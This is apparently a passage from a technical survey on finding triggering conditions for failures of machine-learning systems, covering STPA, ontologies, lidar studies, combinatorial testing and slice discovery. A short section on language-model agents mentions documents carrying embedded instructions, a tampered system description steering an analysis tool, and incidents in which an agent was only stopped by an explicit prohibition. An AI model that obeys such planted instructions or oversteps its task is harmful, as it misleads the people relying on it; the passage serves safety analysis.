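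Graubohm and colleagues reject an earlier criticism that STPA amounts to random brainstorming, because the analysts look for the causes of specific hazards. They leave open whether anyone can adequately check how thorough an analysis was, and whether the method works for larger systems. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) illustrates the workload with a small system, whose five components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The paper proposes using language models to help engineers with the third and fourth steps.

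### Ontologies

An ontology can reduce the work of thinking up conditions. Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, built one ontology of things in the environment and another of the stages of perception. The first covers objects the car must recognise, such as pedestrians, objects it should ignore, such as leaves, and conditions such as rain and light. For a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, the second covers the pulse's emission, its reflection and return, and the processing by software that recognises objects.

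The engineers pair each property of a thing with each stage and assume the worst plausible value. For example, pairing an obstacle's surface material with the strength of the reflected pulse gives "a carton made of low-reflective material on the road". The ontology also includes relationships such as "hidden by" and "similar to", so it can produce combinations such as a pedestrian whose legs are behind traffic barrels and whose clothes are a similar colour to the barrels. Finally, the engineers grade each condition from 1 to 4 for probability and for criticality.

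Xing and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to a self-driving road sweeper with one camera and two lidars. They derived 87 conditions from seven elements of the environment and tested 20 of them on a campus road.

| Effect on the sweeper | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Near collision, stopped by the safety driver | 2 |
| Risky behaviour after misclassifying a pedestrian | 6 |
| Hesitant braking for a pedestrian | 5 |
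| Unintended but harmless behaviour | 2 |
| No unexpected behaviour | 5 |

Strong sunlight behind a pedestrian at nightfall led to risky behaviour, but a streetlamp behind a pedestrian at night did not. Both conditions came from the same reasoning, and only testing could show which one led to risky behaviour. The success rate of 15 in 20 may not hold for the other 67 conditions, because the team chose typical conditions to test rather than random ones.

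The method has a stronger basis for sensors than for the software that interprets their data. Physics explains why water droplets on a lidar scatter its beam, but Xing and colleagues consider theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical. For that stage, they assume only that an object becomes harder to recognise when its usual features are missing or resemble something else.

Planning software has no sensor, so its analysts have to rely more on experience. Conrad and Schildbach used seven of the methods that ISO 21448 suggests, including brainstorming about unusual motorway situations, and listed 40 conditions for their trajectory planner. One was a traffic jam in which drivers must clear a path for ambulances. The planner had no rule for this situation. They also identified an insufficiency in the planner's solver, which may fail to find a safe path even when one exists,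 but they knew of no specific condition that would trigger this failure.

### What an entry contains

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* includes part of a real analysis sheet for a robot vehicle with four lidars and an emergency brake. The sheet's entry for heavy snow contains most of what a catalogue needs, but it has no fields for evidence and status, so the last two rows here describe the stage the analysis had reached.

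| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Heavy snow: visibility below 500 metres and precipitation above 5 mm per hour |
| Insufficiency | The lidars' range may shrink until they cannot see the obstacle |
| Behaviour | The robot fails to stop before it reaches the obstacle |
| Severity | S2, on a scale from S0 to S3 |
| Exposure | E1, the lowest of four classes |
| Measure | Add radar as a second type of sensor |
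| Evidence | Discussion among experts and developers |
| Status | Potential |

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* traces the 500-metre visibility threshold in the first row to a British standard for describing driving conditions. The formula in the robot's specification gives a safe distance from an obstacle of only about 40 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. The threshold therefore identifies a type of weather rather than the visibility at which this robot becomes dangerous.

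The sheet also lists heavy rain, because wet asphalt lengthens the braking distance. Heavy rain is a triggering condition for the brakes but only a circumstance of harm for the lidars. If the entry were just "heavy rain", engineers would be unsure whether to improve the sensors or increase the safe distance.

A measure can also limit the conditions in which the system may operate. Conrad and Schildbach raised their planner's minimum operating temperature from −20 to +4 °C because of ice, and restricted it to motorways with game fences because of large animals. They also limited the car's speed so that it could always stop within the six seconds that the planner looks ahead. These restrictions make the system safer without improving its software, but they also make it less useful.

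### A lidar study that sent surprises back to the experts

All of these methods can miss conditions the experts did not think of. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) looked for such omissions by comparing experts' expectations with data. They worked at the car supplier Bosch, using a test car with four lidars on its roof and a neural network that detected other vehicles. They studied missed detections, in which the network failed to find a vehicle that was present in the labelled data.

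Two lidar experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities. In it, three things could directly cause a missed detection: occlusion (another object blocks the view), truncation (the vehicle is partly outside the sensor's field of view) and reflections from the road. Weather had an indirect effect because it changed the state of the road and the light, which influenced reflections.

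The experts supplied the arrows, and the researchers calculated the probabilities from 80% of the data:

P(miss | circumstances) = vehicles missed in those circumstances / all vehicles in those circumstances

They then used the remaining 20% to look for unexpected outcomes. For each vehicle, they used the diagram to look up the probability of the actual outcome. An outcome counted as rare if it was as improbable as the least probable 5% in the training data. This could be a miss where the diagram predicted a detection, or the reverse. If more than 5% of the outcomes in a scene were rare, the scene went back to the experts. On average, this happened to 3.68% of test scenes.

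The experts then tried to explain these scenes by reviewing 62 of them, all from the test for missed detections. They found no new condition in 29 and suggested at least one in the other 33. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each. They also found five cases of cars loaded on a trailer and eight of labelling errors, which are faults in the data rather than conditions on the road.

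To check a suggestion, the researchers added it to the diagram, recalculated the probabilities and counted the flagged scenes again. Fewer flagged scenes meant that the new diagram explained the data better.

| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed detections | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
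| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Type of road affects missed detections | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) affects missed detections | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects missed detections | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The experts therefore added a condition they had originally left out, and the data did not support another that they had thought plausible. The percentages measure how well the diagram fits, so the 25% figure for traffic density does not mean that the lidar missed 25% fewer vehicles.

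The new arrows also changed an existing estimate. Dense traffic hides vehicles behind one another and also affects detection in other ways, so it distorts the observed link between occlusion and missed detections, as rain did with umbrellas in the earlier example. Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), corrected for this. In one area about 50 to 70 metres from the car, the observed probability of missing a largely hidden vehicle was 0.79, but the estimated probability if occlusion were imposed was 0.95. Engineers with a limit of 0.8 would have wrongly accepted the system based on the first figure. The correction assumes that the experts drew the right arrows, which nobody checked by changing the traffic on a real road.

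The data limited what the study could find. They included 199,645 points from highways but only 863 from urban roads, so the experts could not reach a conclusion about the type of road. The data had no labels for cars on trailers, so the researchers could not test that suggestion. They also split the same recordings at random into training and test data, which made the two sets similar. The low share of flagged scenes partly reflects this similarity, so it cannot be read as the share of conditions that the experts missed.

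Adee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no argument that the result is complete. An unlisted third factor might even account for the apparent effect of traffic density. The method does leave experts with far fewer scenes to examine, chosen because the experts' existing list did not explain them.

### Confirming a condition in simulation

The catalogue entry for heavy snow is still only a "potential" triggering condition. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* describes how to confirm such a condition in simulation. Engineers first express the condition as limits on measurable quantities. For heavy snow, these are visibility of at most 500 metres, brightness between 1 and 2,000 lux, and a 20% reduction in road friction. They run a scenario without the condition as a baseline, run it again with the condition, and compare the results on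 a measure such as time to collision. They then vary the limits to find where performance becomes unacceptable.

Suppose the robot vehicle stops safely in simulated snow until visibility falls below 60 metres. The catalogue entry should then give 60 metres as the threshold, which engineers could use to decide when the vehicle must slow down. If the vehicle stopped safely at every level of visibility, they could mark the condition as tested and without effect.

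Showing that a condition triggers hazardous behaviour requires a comparison run without it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) counts a scenario as a triggering condition if the system violates a safety constraint at any time during the simulation. By that rule, snow would count as a triggering condition if a robot hit an obstacle in snow, even if it also hit the obstacle in clear weather.

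Simulation results also depend on how accurately the sensors are simulated. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* warns that artificial data can look realistic to a person but differ from real data in ways that matter to a network. A 60-metre threshold found in simulation would therefore still need some confirmation in real snow.

### Combinations of conditions

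Testing entries one at a time leaves out their combinations. A catalogue of 30 conditions contains 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and if each condition can be present or absent, there are more than a billion possible situations. When Conrad and Schildbach planned simulations with extreme values for wind, friction, vehicle weight and other parameters, they limited the number of combinations by making two values extreme at a time and leaving most of the others at normal levels.

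One shortcut is to calculate the effect of combined conditions from the effect of each condition alone. The validation tool treats heavy snow at night as heavy snow plus night, and applies the stricter limit wherever the two overlap. This works for brightness, but it cannot represent an effect that neither condition has alone, such as headlights lighting up falling snow in front of a camera.

Combinatorial test design covers several combinations with each test. A "covering array" is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two conditions, or for any three or more if engineers choose a higher setting. Four tests are enough for three conditions, although there are eight possible situations:

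| Test | Rain | Night | Pedestrian partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of "yes" and "no". The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of conditions, and eight tests can cover every pair among 30 conditions. But the four tests above never include a partly hidden pedestrian on a rainy night, so they would miss a failure that occurs only when all three conditions are present.

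How much this matters depends on how many conditions a typical failure requires. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites evidence that testing combinations of two to four conditions can find more than 90% of software failures. This figure may not apply to neural networks, whose outputs can depend on many features at once. *TestifAI* (2026) says the method assumes that small combinations are important, and notes that earlier applications to deep learning aimed for varied tests and did not model how conditions interact.

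A learned model that fails in 3% of cases when a pair of conditions is present will usually pass a single test of that pair, so each test needs many repetitions with different scenes. Each of the eight tests for 30 conditions would also include many conditions at once, so it would be unclear which of them caused a failure. Some of the combinations, such as thick fog with glaring sun, might not be possible.

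Developers can also use the idea to check data they already have. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a dataset. If a training set has rainy scenes and night scenes but no rainy nights, developers can use the measure to find the gap. The measure only works for labelled properties, and developers must first divide continuous properties such as brightness into a few levels.

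### Language models and agents

Some of this work also applies to language models, particularly agents that use tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards in an agent's workflow, such as leaking sensitive data or overwriting critical records. For the online shop's refund agent, "pay a refund" is a command much like "brake". The agent could fail to pay a refund that is due, pay one for another customer's order, pay before the returned goods arrive, or pay twice. Analysts can produce this list without knowing anything about the model, because the shop decides which tools the agent can use.

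Analysis is harder when tasks are open-ended. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that methods which start from a fixed list of functions fail for robots that follow free-form instructions, because each new instruction can create behaviour that nobody listed. The most general analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), applies STPA to advanced AI systems and identifies eight hazards. One resulting constraint is that safeguards must always match the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A developer can use this constraint to review its organisation, but it doesn't identify specific inputs to test.

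The hardest step is explaining why a model would take an unsafe action. An engineer knows before any test that low sun can dazzle a camera, but no comparable theory predicts which wording or conversation will lead an agent to refund the wrong customer. Guide words can at least suggest candidates when applied to the agent's input. "No" might suggest a missing statement of what is forbidden, "more" a very long conversation, and "as well as" a document that contains its own instructions. The Anthropic incidents make the first plausible, since a clear prohibition stopped Opus 4.7. The other two remain guesses until someone tests them, although adding text to a prompt is far easier than testing a vehicle on a snowy motorway.

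STPA also finds hazards in the software around a model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies the method to a tool that uses language models for hazard analysis. The hazards include the tool emailing a report before validation errors are resolved, and a tampered system description steering the analysis. The paper attributes such hazards to the software around the model rather than to any single model, so replacing the model would not remove them.

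For agents, engineers can sometimes prevent the harm without identifying the triggering condition. Doshi and colleagues want to turn the results of STPA into enforceable rules about where data may flow and in what order an agent may use its tools. For example, a payment system that rejects any refund for another customer's order would stop the mistake whether a long conversation or a misleading document had caused it. Such a rule is harder to write when the text itself is harmful, as with biased or dangerous advice, because the software would have to judge what the text means. Developers then still need to know which inputs trigger the harmful output.

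## Finding groups of inputs with high error rates

Expert analysis finds only the conditions that somebody thinks of. Developers who have a trained model and labelled test data can also look for groups of inputs on which the model is wrong unusually often. Researchers call such a group a slice, and the search for slices slice discovery.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes networks that were trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. As a result, the networks often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may not have been treated yet. A developer could compare the error rates with and without a drain if the X-rays had labels for drains, but often they don't, and the developer has no reason to suspect that drains matter.

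### What counts as a slice

Slice discovery takes a trained model and a set of test inputs with their correct answers. It returns one or more groups of inputs, each of which should meet two requirements:

- The error rate in the group exceeds the model's average by more than a chosen margin, ε. In symbols, P(error | slice) > P(error) + ε.
- The group is coherent, which usually means that its members share something a person would recognise as a single concept.

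The test inputs must be separate from the training data. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that a network often fits its training data almost perfectly, so its few errors there are a poor guide to its performance on new inputs.

Groups of inputs that have both a high error rate and a shared property are hard to find when nobody has labelled that property. Meeting either requirement alone is easy. If a model gets 500 out of 10,000 images wrong, a group of exactly those 500 has an error rate of 100%, but the images may have nothing else in common. "Photographs taken indoors" is a coherent group, but the model may do as well on these as on any others.

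A useful slice contains successes as well as failures, so its error rate shows how often the model fails on such inputs. A group made only of failures always has an error rate of 100%. A named slice therefore resembles a triggering condition, with an error rate in place of P(H|C). But slice discovery usually counts the errors of one component on single inputs, such as a pedestrian missed in one image. Engineers still have to work out whether those errors would make the whole vehicle behave hazardously.

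### How Domino works

Domino is the method that later researchers most often compare their own with. It has three steps.

1. **Embed.** Domino computes an embedding of each image with a network such as CLIP, whose developers trained it on pictures paired with text. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the words "a dog on a beach" get similar embeddings, so images that a person would describe in the same way tend to lie close together.
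2. **Slice.** Domino divides the images into groups that are similar in three respects: their embeddings, their correct labels and the model's predictions.
3. **Describe.** Domino chooses a phrase for each group from a list of thousands of candidates.

The second step uses a mixture model, a statistical model which assumes that each image comes from one of several hidden groups. The probability that group j would produce a particular image is proportional to

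P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

where z is the image's embedding, y its correct label and ŷ the model's prediction. The algorithm alternates between estimating which group each image belongs to and updating the description of each group, until the fit stops improving. In the X-ray example, one group might contain similar-looking images for which the label is nearly always "collapsed lung" and the prediction nearly always "healthy".

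The number γ controls the balance between the two requirements. When γ is zero, the algorithm groups images only by appearance, and when γ is very high, it groups them by type of error, however different they look.

To find a phrase, Domino averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. The subtraction removes whatever all X-rays of collapsed lungs have in common, and the phrase closest to the remainder should describe what is unusual about this group.

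Someone must be able to recognise a triggering condition without looking at the model's output. Domino groups images partly by the model's predictions, so a group cannot itself be a triggering condition. Only the group's description could be one, and it may also fit many images that Domino left out.

### Other definitions of coherence

A model can get two similar-looking images wrong for different reasons. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a slice as coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason". The researchers look for that reason in the training data. For each test example, their method, InfEmbed, estimates how much the error would change if developers removed training examples one at a time and retrained the model. This gives each test example a list with one number per training example. InfEmbed compresses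 the lists, typically to 100 numbers, and groups the test examples whose lists are similar.

On a standard set of photographs, one of the resulting slices combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that did most to cause these errors all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. An analyst would probably not have thought of this combination. But before a tester could use the slice, someone would have to replace "vine snakes and clocks" with a better description, perhaps "long thin objects". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that InfEmbed leaves this step to the user.

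InfEmbed also found a slice of 139 news articles on which a topic classifier was right only 3% of the time. The articles were labelled "science and technology", but the classifier had put most of them under "business". They were about topics such as Intel's profits, so the labels were probably wrong, and a developer who tried to fix the classifier would have made it worse.

Yu and colleagues define coherence by how closely a group's members are connected. Their method links each input to its nearest neighbours among the embeddings. The "manifold compactness" of a group is the number of links between its members, divided by the number of members. The method then looks for the group, up to a fixed size, that maximises

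total error + λ × links within the group

where λ sets the importance of coherence. This works for any model whose errors can be expressed as a number, whereas Domino needs a classifier. Yu and colleagues applied it to an object detector for driving, which they scored by average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 100%. The detector scored 71% on pedestrians overall but 54% on the slice, and 69% on traffic lights overall but 57% on the slice. The sampled images from both slices were all taken at night. Any engineer would have suspected darkness, so this result is more useful as a check on the method than as a discovery.

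Once a compact group has been found, someone still has to describe what its inputs have in common. Yu and colleagues did this for a slice of toxic comments that a classifier had mostly classified as harmless. They gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from the whole category, and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT answered that the comments in the slice tended to defend marginalised groups, and the researchers then read the comments to check this.

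### Starting from a named condition

Newer methods often reverse the order. They use a language model to propose conditions in words and then test each one against the data.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) takes the average embedding of the images that a model classified correctly, subtracts the average for those it got wrong, and searches medical reports for the sentences closest to the result. For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, these sentences mention chest tubes. Using only the sentences, a language model generates the hypothesis that the classifier depends on the tubes. The method then selects the images that seem to have no tube, and accepts them as a slice if their error rate is at least 10% above that of the whole class. It can also generate hypotheses from patient records or image files, about conditions such as the patient's age or the angle of the X-ray.

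*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest difficult conditions, such as "bicycle at night", from a short description of the task and from captions of the images in the dataset. A second model, which processes both images and text, scores every object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits each condition. Zhang and colleagues keep a condition if errors become more common as the score rises. They kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", for which there was no consistent trend. There were too few cars hidden by trees to reach a conclusion.

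Most of the good hypotheses came from the language model's general knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, hypotheses based on the task description alone scored 0.62, those based on the captions alone scored 0.21, and those based on both scored 0.73. The method therefore generates ideas much as experts do when brainstorming, and may share their blind spots, but it also tests every idea.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) applies to models that first predict named concepts and then base their decision on them. It separates slices where the model gets a concept wrong from slices where every concept is right but the combination is rare. Koopman's construction worker with a stop sign could belong to the second kind, since a network might recognise the worker, the pole and the sign but misjudge what they mean together.

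### False discoveries

A search through many groups will find some that have high error rates just by chance. Suppose developers sort pedestrians into 200 groups of 100, using features such as clothing, weather and background. Their detector's true miss rate is 20% in five of the groups and 5% in the other 195. The developers don't know these rates, and they flag every group with at least ten misses.

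All five weak groups will almost certainly reach ten misses. An ordinary group will have five misses on average but has a 2.8% chance of reaching ten, so about five or six of the 195 ordinary groups will too. About half of the flagged groups are therefore false discoveries. The developers then collect data on 100 new pedestrians from each flagged group and apply the same threshold.

| | Groups | Flagged in the search | Flagged again with new data |
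|---|---|---|---|
| Real weakness (20% missed) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No weakness (5% missed) | 195 | 5.5 on average | 0.2 on average |

The second test removes nearly all the false discoveries, because luck in the first sample has no effect on the second. Developers usually get the second sample by splitting their test data before they start.

Real searches are more vulnerable than the one in this example, because there are far more than 200 possible groups. Many methods also use the errors to set the boundaries between groups, so even for a group with a real weakness, the error rate in the search data will be higher than the true rate.

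Corrections for multiple tests can limit the problem further. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one (*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, 2025). Most corrections now aim to control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of reported findings that are false. *SubROC* (2025) searches one half of the data, compares each group it finds with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance from the other half, and then corrects for the number of groups tested.

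Developers often do not know in advance how many hypotheses they will test. Slice Finder, an early tool described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), handles this with a budget for false positives. Every test uses up some of the budget, and every significant finding adds to it. DISCO, a method presented in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), guarantees a low false discovery rate when hypotheses arrive one after another. The paper leaves open what to do when testers reuse data or modify a hypothesis. Testers are likely to do both, for example by changing "snow" to "snow at night" after looking at the first results.

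New data from the same source cannot show that a condition causes the errors. In the earlier example of umbrellas and rain, a second sample would show the same high lift for umbrellas. Separating the effect of umbrellas from that of rain requires changing the inputs.

### Scores on planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers test a method by planting some and counting how many it finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created three kinds of weakness: a group that was rare in the training data, a misleading link between the label and some other property (like the one between collapsed lungs and drains), and a group with many wrong labels.

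Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. But when the weakness in the photographs was a misleading link, a much simpler method that only sorts images by label and prediction outperformed Domino's mixture model.

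Later methods scored higher on versions of the same benchmark. The usual measure is the proportion of a reported slice's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice. The table gives the results for photographs.

| Planted weakness | Domino (Wang and colleagues) | InfEmbed | Domino (Yu and colleagues) | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 40% | 65% | 53% | 61% |
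| Misleading link | 45% | 55% | 36% | 47% |
| Wrong labels | 60% | 67% | 52% | 61% |

Both newer methods beat Domino on all three kinds of weakness. But Domino's score differs by 8 to 13 percentage points between the two papers, which used different sets of test cases, so the table can't show which newer method is better.

A higher detection rate can also come with more false alarms. On a second benchmark, made of simple artificial images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses and its closest competitor, PlaneSpot, found 85%. But InfEmbed's false discovery rate was 15%, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot.

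Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark that is closer to real failures. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several detectors and defined 21 slices, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. GH-ESD produced 102 slices, of which 74% matched one of the 21, and it covered 90% of the 21. The best earlier method, which combines simple tags, produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched. But Zhang and colleagues had replaced every error outside the 21 slices with the correct answer. Real test data contain scattered errors that can form false slices, so the task is easier on this benchmark than in practice.

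### Do people draw the right conclusion from a slice?

A benchmark can show that a method groups the right images together, but a developer still has to work out what the images have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do this correctly.

They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of randomly chosen errors. PlaneSpot differs from Domino mainly in using the tested model's internal representation of the images, along with its confidence in each prediction. The random errors served as a baseline, since a developer without a special tool would probably look through some of the model's mistakes.

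This gave 60 sets of images. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each judged 12 sets, so three people judged each set. They did not know which method had produced the sets. They looked at up to 20 images at a time, with the errors marked, and described the group on which they thought the model did badly. They also marked the images that fitted the description and rated how hard it had been to write.

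To check each description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find images that might match, confirmed up to 40 by eye, and measured how often the model recognised the object in them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these images than on a comparison sample of the same kind of object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

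| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

The only statistically significant difference in the share of correct descriptions was between Domino and the random errors. Domino therefore helped, but more than a quarter of the conclusions people drew from its slices were wrong, as were about half of those they drew with PlaneSpot.

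The participants had no easy way to tell which of their descriptions were correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of these slices, and they gave three different ones for 30%.

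A description can fit nearly every image in a group of errors even if the condition it describes does not make errors more likely. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 stop signs in snow, and a detector misses 100 of them, the same 10% rate as in other weather. A method that looks for similar-looking errors could return 20 of those missed signs. "Stop signs in snow" would describe all 20 images, even though snow does not affect the detector's error rate. The group shows only that snow is common among these errors, so the developer has to check the other 980 snowy signs to learn how common errors are in snow. The 20 images might still share a narrower condition, such as snow stuck to the sign itself.

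Johnson and colleagues suspect that existing methods encourage this mistake because they are designed to return groups with high error rates. Such methods tend to pick the examples of a concept on which the model performs worst and leave out the rest.

The exact percentages depend on how the researchers collected the matching images. CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical pictures, which are easier to recognise. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the broccoli images that CLIP ranked highest, but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues tried to allow for this by also using CLIP to select the comparison sample. When they compared the matching images with the whole class, fewer descriptions counted as correct. Domino still came first and random errors last in every variation they tried. The participants were students looking at everyday objects, and a radiologist looking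 at slices of X-rays might do better.

### Treating slices as hypotheses

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) accept this criticism in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* and respond by separating two tasks. Slice discovery, like testing or reading through errors, suggests hypotheses. A developer then has to check each hypothesis against all the relevant data, including the examples the model got right.

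Their tool, SemSlicer, does the second task for text. The user gives it a condition such as "Muslim". SemSlicer turns the condition into a yes-or-no question, adds a few worked examples, and has a language model answer the question for every text in the dataset. The developer can then calculate the error rate over the matching texts. A keyword search would take less computation, but it would miss any text that refers to the subject indirectly.

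Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four datasets that already had labels for the relevant property. According to those labels, the models did significantly worse on seven slices. SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other, even though its selection of texts was far from perfect. However, when Yang and colleagues examined 40 texts that SemSlicer had seemingly included by mistake, they judged that 24 did belong and that the human labellers had missed them. Checking one condition across 6,000 comments cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human labellers.

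The test shows that a language model can replace human labellers for this purpose. The seven weaknesses may still not appear in new data. The human labels and SemSlicer's answers referred to the same texts, so a group that looked weak by chance would have looked weak under both.

This kind of check would have caught most of the wrong descriptions in the Johnson study, since the researchers identified them in essentially the same way. The study is therefore a strong reason to check slices before adding them to a catalogue, but only a weak reason to avoid using slice discovery to find candidates. In ISO's terms, an unchecked slice describes at most a "potential" triggering condition.

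People often change a hypothesis while checking it. A researcher who tried SemSlicer first asked for texts about gender, but many of the results merely contained words such as "she". The researcher realised they were actually interested in unequal power between people, so Yang and colleagues reran the tool with "power imbalance" as the condition. Such a revision improves the description, but it also adds to the number of hypotheses tried on the same data, so the final version needs a test on new data.

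### What slice discovery needs

Slice discovery depends on correct answers for the test inputs. These exist for many classification tasks, but an open-ended question to a chatbot has no single correct answer, so a person or another model must first judge every response. *EvalTree* (2025) shows that a similar search is possible for language models. It looks for weak areas in one part of a set of mathematics problems or user conversations, then measures the model's performance in those areas on the other part. People may also have to decide which inputs belong to a slice. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to reduce this work by choosing which examples a person should label, using toxic text detection as its test case.

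The data must also contain enough examples of the condition. If a condition occurs in one input out of 10,000 and the model fails on 3% of the inputs that have it, a million test inputs will contain only about 100 examples and three failures. Distinguishing those failures from chance would require a much larger sample. In the Johnson study, the researchers left 44 of the 180 descriptions unchecked because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each among those they inspected. Slice discovery therefore works least well for rare conditions, which also take the longest to appear in ordinary driving or use. Developers can collect or generate more examples of a condition, but only if they already suspect it.

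Methods that group inputs by their embeddings can find only properties that the embeddings represent. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP treats a description much like an unordered collection of words. Such an embedding might not distinguish a pedestrian touching a stop sign from a worker holding one, because both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign. An embedding of a whole image can also lose a detail that matters for one object in it. When Zhang and colleagues looked for faces partly hidden by objects, 80% of their top ten results were correct when they directed the model to each face, compared with 60% when they used the whole image.

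The tested model's own internal representation is not always a good substitute. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, it did nearly 15 percentage points worse than CLIP overall, although the gap was much smaller for misleading links. A model that relies on chest drains has to represent them, but a model that fails on a rare object may fail because it never learned to represent that object. Methods that start from named concepts avoid some of these problems, but they can only test the concepts on their list. A search that finds no slices is therefore weak evidence that a model has none. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, and advise developers to keep running standard tests on representative data.

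## Grouping observed failures by cause

Slice discovery needs test inputs with known correct answers. Developers of chatbots and agents often have only failures, such as user complaints, incident reports or records of tasks that went wrong. They can sort these into failure clusters, which are groups of similar failures. Unlike a slice, a cluster contains no successes, so it can show what goes wrong and suggest why, but it can't show how likely failure is under a particular condition.

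### Common failures and likely failures

Suppose the online shop's refund agent handles 100,000 requests in a month and pays the wrong amount in 200 of them. The developers sort the 200 failures by the kind of request.

| Kind of request | Failures | All requests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | 120 | 90,000 | 0.13% |
| Return of an item bought with a discount code | 50 | 9,000 | 0.56% |
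| Return of a gift that someone else paid for | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |

Ordinary returns form the largest cluster, but only because most requests are ordinary returns. Their failure rate is the lowest of the three and their lift is about 0.17, so they are not a triggering condition. Gift returns form the smallest cluster but have a lift of about 17.

Developers who had kept only the failures would see only the first column of numbers. That is enough to calculate each condition's share of the failures, but for the failure rate they also need the overall rate P(H) and the exposure P(C):

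P(H|C) = share × P(H) / P(C)

For gift returns, this is 15% × 0.2% / 1% = 3%. Without the exposure (the 1%), the developers can't tell whether a condition accounts for many failures because it is dangerous or because it is common.

Some published taxonomies have the same gap. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only conversations between agents that ended in a wrong answer, a limitation it acknowledges. A misunderstanding that is common in those conversations might be just as common in the ones that ended in a correct answer.

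### Where the failures come from

Incident databases collect public reports of harm involving AI systems. They include an incident only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to the system and reports it. They also do not record when the same system worked properly.

User complaints are more numerous but have similar limits. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied what Reddit users wrote about seven chatbots. After filtering top-ranking posts and their comments, they kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. A language model extracted the reported risks and assigned each to one of seven categories from a US government framework. It chose the right category for 87% of 200 entries that the researchers had coded themselves.

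Users most often discussed problems with validity and reliability, such as wrong answers. Beyond these, they associated Gemini more with privacy problems and Claude more with security problems. These differences could come from the chatbots themselves, from who uses each one, or from which complaints get the most votes. The study counts discussions of risk, so it can't show how often users of either chatbot run into these problems.

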